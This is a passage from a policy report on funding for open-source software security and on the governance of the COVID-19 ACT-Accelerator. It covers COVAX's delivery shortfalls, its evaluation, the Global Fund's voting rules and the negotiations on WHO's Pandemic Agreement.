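In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, 60% of maintainers said they received no pay for their open-source work. Tidelift had an interest in this finding because its business was paying maintainers to meet the needs of its corporate customers. Behlendorf doubts that a lack of direct pay for developers is the main problem, because most of them write open-source code as part of another job. He thinks the shortage is in security reviews and other work that mainly benefits strangers. His view fits OpenSSL in 2014, when customers would pay for new features but not for checking old code. It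 fits XZ less well, because Collin had no employer who needed the work.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon were still supporting Alpha-Omega four years after it began, making it the best counterexample to the claim that corporate funding does not last. It has a staff whose job is to ask for the next payment and show what the last one achieved, which may be why it has lasted better than a general promise made at a summit.

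Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is another model. It began in 2022 as a government fund for maintaining basic software and had invested more than €20 million by the end of 2024. Its recipients include Log4j and curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Public money doesn't depend on which software a donor company uses, though parliament can still cut the budget. A fund like this can also pay for routine work in years when nothing has gone wrong.

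### Too many reports

By 2026, AI tools had made reports of software flaws very easy to produce, but somebody still had to check them. Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* describes how Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's cash rewards after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed him. Many such reports were worthless. Better models create a different burden, because their reports are usually right and the maintainer then has to write a fix.

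A rise in reports doesn't mean that the software is getting worse. Walden's study of OpenSSL shows that the project had few known flaws before Heartbleed mainly because few people were looking for them.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage the money. Anthropic gave more the next month as part of Project Glasswing. All the March donors develop or sell AI tools, so they have a commercial reason to show that AI helps defenders. But they gave the money before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that companies can act before the worst news coverage.

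OpenSSF argues that the test of success is whether maintainers can use AI to reduce risk and repair serious flaws faster. This is a better measure than the number of flaws found or dollars promised.

The March donation is roughly the right size for the 4,458 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that had no known fix in November. If an average repair takes three days, including tests, and a developer costs $600 a day, each repair would cost $1,800 and all 4,458 would cost about $8 million. But many maintainers have other jobs and can't suddenly take on more work, as OpenSSL found in 2014 when it had paying customers waiting. The list also covers only flaws found with one company's models, and new reports keep arriving.

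A one-time donation is therefore a poor match for the problem. It would be better for companies that scan other people's code at large scale to pay into a common fund for each confirmed flaw they report, perhaps the $1,800 in this example, or to supply a tested fix with the report. Funding would then rise with the maintainers' workload, whether or not the flaws were in the news. Only large companies should pay, because an independent researcher might keep quiet about a flaw if reporting it meant paying.

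## The COVID-19 ACT-Accelerator

In April 2020, a group of health agencies formed the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A) to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them fairly between countries. The international response to COVID-19 relied mostly on public money, unlike open-source security, which lost some corporate support when companies turned their attention to AI. People could also see the danger of COVID-19 without technical expertise. ACT-A helped deliver well over a billion vaccine doses, but many came too late to have their full benefit.

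### Separate agencies without a common board

The World Health Organization (WHO), France, the European Commission and the Gates Foundation launched the ACT-Accelerator less than three months after WHO declared an international emergency. There was no time to build a new organisation, so existing ones divided the work. Koskinen had used trade associations for the same reason in 1998. Moon, Armstrong and colleagues traced the structure through public documents in *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (2022).

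| Pillar | Lead agencies |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, including the purchasing scheme COVAX | CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries |
| Treatments | Unitaid and the Wellcome Trust |
| Tests | FIND, which develops diagnostics, and the Global Fund |
| Health systems | The World Bank and the Global Fund, and later WHO |

ACT-A was not a legal entity. Donors paid the agencies directly, and each agency answered to its own board. A Facilitation Council of 27 governments, co-chaired by Norway and South Africa, first met in September 2020. It could advise and help raise money, but it had no power to make decisions or oversee the agencies. Third World Network reported that the plan was for a small council lasting 12 to 18 months.

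Drug and vaccine makers took part through three trade associations, which were among ACT-A's founding partners and later belonged to its Principals Group, along with the lead agencies. Civil society organizations got a standing invitation to the Principals Group only in June 2021, 14 months after the launch. Nine rich countries belonged to the first steering group, but Moon and colleagues found no sign that any poorer country's government had helped create ACT-A.

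### From a pledge to an injection

Suppose a donor government wanted to pay for a nurse's vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. COVAX was supposed to work roughly like this:

1. The donor pays Gavi. In December 2020, 92 poorer countries and territories qualified for vaccines that donors paid for, and another 97 were paying for their own.
2. CEPI invests in development and factories. Gavi promises to buy a certain volume before any regulator has approved the vaccine, so the manufacturer can expand production early.
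3. WHO's rules divide the doses between countries. Health workers and people at high risk come first, until each country has enough for 20% of its population.
4. The country fills in a checklist on its readiness. If it needs very cold storage, the equipment takes three to six months to arrive.
5. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, delivers the doses, and a local clinic vaccinates the nurse.

The agencies worked together fairly well on the first three steps, where each did work it already knew. Nunes, Mckee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people from agencies, companies, universities and campaign groups for *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’*. The interviewees generally thought Gavi and CEPI were the natural choice to lead COVAX.

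COVAX had too few doses to distribute. Rich governments had signed their own advance contracts with manufacturers. Then in March 2021 the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main early supplier, suspended deliveries because India needed the vaccine. *Lessons from the ACT-Accelerator* (Rahman, 2023) quotes an estimate that the G7 countries and the EU would have 769.8 million doses to spare that year, after vaccinating 75% of their people, giving boosters to 20% and allowing for 10% waste.

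The last two steps also went badly in some places. According to World Bank figures that Rahman cites, 85% of the countries assessed had a national vaccination plan by March 2021, but only 30% had a process for training vaccinators and 27% had a strategy for engaging the public. Rwanda received a day's notice of one shipment. The Congo and South Sudan returned doses in the spring of 2021, during the shortage. A colleague in the Congo told Rahman that COVAX had not involved provincial health leaders or made enough use of community workers trained during the Ebola response.

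### Why rich countries bought first

The rich countries' purchases did great harm, but it's easy to see why their governments made them. In an invented example, two countries each have 10 million people at high risk and 40 million at low risk, and there are 20 million doses. Every 1,000 doses save ten lives if they go to people at high risk, or one life if they go to people at low risk.

- If the countries share the doses equally, they save 200,000 lives.
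- If the richer country buys them all, it saves 110,000 lives, all of them its own citizens.

If the richer government keeps the other country's half, it saves 10,000 more of its own people and lets 100,000 foreigners die. Its voters will hold it responsible for whether the 10,000 at home live.

Everyone could see the danger, which helped ACT-A raise money but also made each government want to get vaccines first. Governments were competing for a scarce supply, unlike the players in the poker-chip experiments or countries repairing their computers for Y2K. An AI emergency could resemble the vaccine shortage if defenders everywhere needed a model that only one country's companies made. Foreign defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 were in a similar position.

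COVAX's founders had foreseen some of this and tried to keep rich countries inside the scheme. They first proposed allocating vaccines by need, but by September 2020 they had adopted different terms for richer and poorer countries, partly to persuade the rich ones to join. Some of the people Nunes and colleagues interviewed thought the compromise was unavoidable, while others thought it gave up the main aim. The compromise seems to have achieved little, since countries that joined could still sign private contracts.

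Campaigners wanted to ease the shortage by suspending patents, as India and South Africa had proposed. Industry representatives answered that companies wouldn't invest without patents. A waiver alone would probably have produced few extra doses in the spring of 2021, because a new manufacturer also needs know-how, equipment and regulatory approval. The campaigners had a better case for attaching conditions to public money. Governments that paid for vaccine development could have required companies to license other manufacturers and teach them the process.

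### Money and deliveries

ACT-A asked donors for $31 billion in June 2020. By October 2022 it had raised $23.5 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator* (2022). The total is about three-quarters of the request, but this overstates how fully donors met it, because the request covered roughly the first year and the total covers two and a half years.

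The funding total isn't broken down into governments, foundations and companies, but governments clearly gave the most. The US Congress alone set aside $4 billion for Gavi in December 2020. Foundations gave money and helped run the pillars, while companies were mainly paid suppliers.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COVAX doses | 2 billion, originally by the end of 2021 | About 1 billion by January 2022; more than 1.7 billion by October 2022 |
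| Vaccination in the poorer countries that COVAX supplied | 20% of people by the end of 2021 | In the very poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by then |

(Nunes and colleagues give an undated figure of 1.2 billion doses, which is probably an earlier count.)

The later doses also did less good. A Kenyan researcher told Nunes and colleagues that most people in African countries had already been infected by the time vaccines were arriving. A dose in early 2021 might have kept a nurse alive, but it counts the same in the total as a dose in late 2022.

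ACT-A did better in some other areas. It supplied 80% of the tests used in Africa in the first year of the pandemic, and helped provide $1 billion worth of oxygen supplies to more than 90 countries. But self-tests were very slow to arrive. Britain's health service offered them free from April 2021, while the Global Fund and UNICEF couldn't buy them in bulk for poorer countries until WHO issued guidelines in March 2022.

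Rahman, who represented civil society in ACT-A, says the Global Fund, FIND, the Gates Foundation and even some WHO staff pressed a few decision-makers at WHO to act. Those officials worried that people wouldn't know what to do after a positive result and wanted more studies. Wanting evidence was reasonable, but nobody at ACT-A had the authority to settle the disagreement or set a deadline.

### What the evaluation found

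The Facilitation Council's co-chairs commissioned an outside evaluation from a firm called Open Consultants. It took three months and drew on more than 100 interviews, 71 survey responses and 13 written submissions.

The evaluators found that too little money had come too late, and recommended having funds available on the first day of the next pandemic. Norway's development minister said the delay had cost many lives. The evaluators also concluded that the model had not done enough to promote accountability and transparency, and that poorer countries should have been included from the start.

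In *ACT-A*, a report for the *Lancet*, Usher (2022) called this a "devastating verdict". Yet most survey respondents were satisfied with ACT-A, and Devex reported that the evaluators considered COVAX the most successful part of the project, though too ambitious. The survey is weak evidence of success, since it was small and the agencies being judged were among the groups consulted. The evaluators found some factual inaccuracies and issued a corrected version later that month, and the agencies published their own comments (WHO, *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)*, 2022).

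ACT-A's leaders had heard most of the criticism before. Civil society groups wrote to them in February 2021 asking who made decisions and who was accountable for what. In October 2021, an earlier review found that outsiders couldn't always tell where ACT-A's responsibility "began and ended", according to Devex's *A review says ACT-A should continue. Experts say changes are needed*.

Moon and colleagues define accountability as a right to hold someone to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and impose a sanction if they haven't. By that definition, the Congolese health ministry couldn't hold COVAX to account for a missing shipment. It could complain to Gavi, but only Gavi's board or donors could sanction Gavi. A consultant at Deloitte told Nunes and colleagues that contracts already kept the manufacturers accountable, because a company that didn't deliver wouldn't get paid. But a contract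 makes the company answerable to the buyer, not to the people waiting for the vaccine. Those people often couldn't read the full contract either, because parts were commercially confidential.

Civil society representatives joined the treatments pillar first and the vaccines pillar last. They began asking for a role in May 2020 but had no place in COVAX's governance until October. In September Rahman attended a call at which WHO presented the 20% target. One campaigner asked what evidence supported the figure. When the representatives asked why they hadn't been involved in writing the plans, they were told they could comment on the final versions.

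The representatives did get regular access to the agencies' leaders, in weekly meetings that Rahman values. They also passed on information the agencies lacked. For example, Rahman raised a complaint that small island states were being quoted rich-country prices, though she doesn't recall getting an answer. Countries that paid for their own vaccines had a stronger position, with a Shareholders Council to represent their interests in COVAX (Gavi wrote its terms of reference). The equivalent group for donor-funded countries first met in January 2021, after COVAX had settled its main rules.

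### Votes at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of ACT-A's lead agencies, gives outsiders much more power. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* describes three voting seats on the fund's board: one for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) from rich countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, and one for communities living with the diseases.

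The board has 20 voting members and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the Fund's bylaws require a two-thirds majority in each of two groups:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Donors | Eight for donor governments, one for foundations, one for companies |
| Recipients | Seven for developing countries, three for civil society and communities |

When everyone is present, a proposal needs seven votes in each group, so four votes in either group can block it. The three civil society members can block a proposal if one developing country joins them. The donors can't outvote the recipients, however much they pay. A fund for independent AI evaluators could copy this rule, with developers in one group and hospitals, researchers and public authorities in the other.

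People living with HIV and other affected groups also vote in the national bodies that develop grant proposals to the Fund and oversee the grants, according to *Leveraging the HIV response to strengthen pandemic preparedness*. A patient group can therefore object to a plan before the money reaches a ministry.

Some evidence suggests that this arrangement has made a difference. *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* concludes that it has protected the interests of civil society and recipient countries, and that the Fund listens to activists more than older institutions such as the World Bank do. *Global health initiative investments and health systems strengthening* found that much of the Fund's spending on governance went to civil society organisations.

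Neither study traces a particular decision to the three seats. Activists helped found the Global Fund, so their political strength could explain both the votes and the spending. It is also unclear how the board answers to taxpayers, who supplied almost 95% of the money.

Rahman found that civil society representatives joined ACT-A's pillars sooner where the lead agency had a longer history of working with civil society, as Unitaid and the Global Fund did. Gavi also had a civil society member on its board, yet the vaccines pillar was the slowest to include representatives. One seat on an agency's board evidently doesn't guarantee a say in its emergency work. Votes probably help most when the people who hold them can block decisions and are in place before the emergency.

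### What survived

ACT-A's main phase ended in September 2022. A six-month transition plan then set out which work would continue, which would move elsewhere or end, and which the agencies would keep on standby in case a dangerous new variant appeared. COVAX closed at the end of 2023.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, is one of the ACT-Accelerator's successors. It pays for preparation between emergencies and had raised about $2 billion by late 2023. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed an additional $10.5 billion a year in international funding. *Challenges in international health financing and implications for the new pandemic fund* reports that the Fund at first resisted having civil society on its board and gave way only under pressure from powerful states and organisations. The Fund still didn't let NGOs submit proposals.

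Spare manufacturing capacity was also hard to keep, because a factory needs customers between pandemics to stay ready for the next one. In South Africa, Aspen Pharmacare prepared a plant to make COVID-19 vaccines but hadn't received any orders a year later, according to an employee of the drug company Merck whom Nunes and colleagues interviewed. Governments had said that Africa needed its own factories, but none had promised to buy from this one after the shortage ended.

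The most ambitious successor is WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. It would address COVAX's supply problem by having participating manufacturers offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But countries left the details to an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. They can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

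Poorer countries would supply samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, and want a firm promise of vaccines in return. Richer countries want to let users download the sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. That would speed up research, but nobody could hold an anonymous company to a promise of vaccines. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that countries still hadn't agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" after the September 2026 round of negotiations.

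A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds before then. The agreement wouldn't oblige any manufacturer to set aside doses if a pandemic began this winter.
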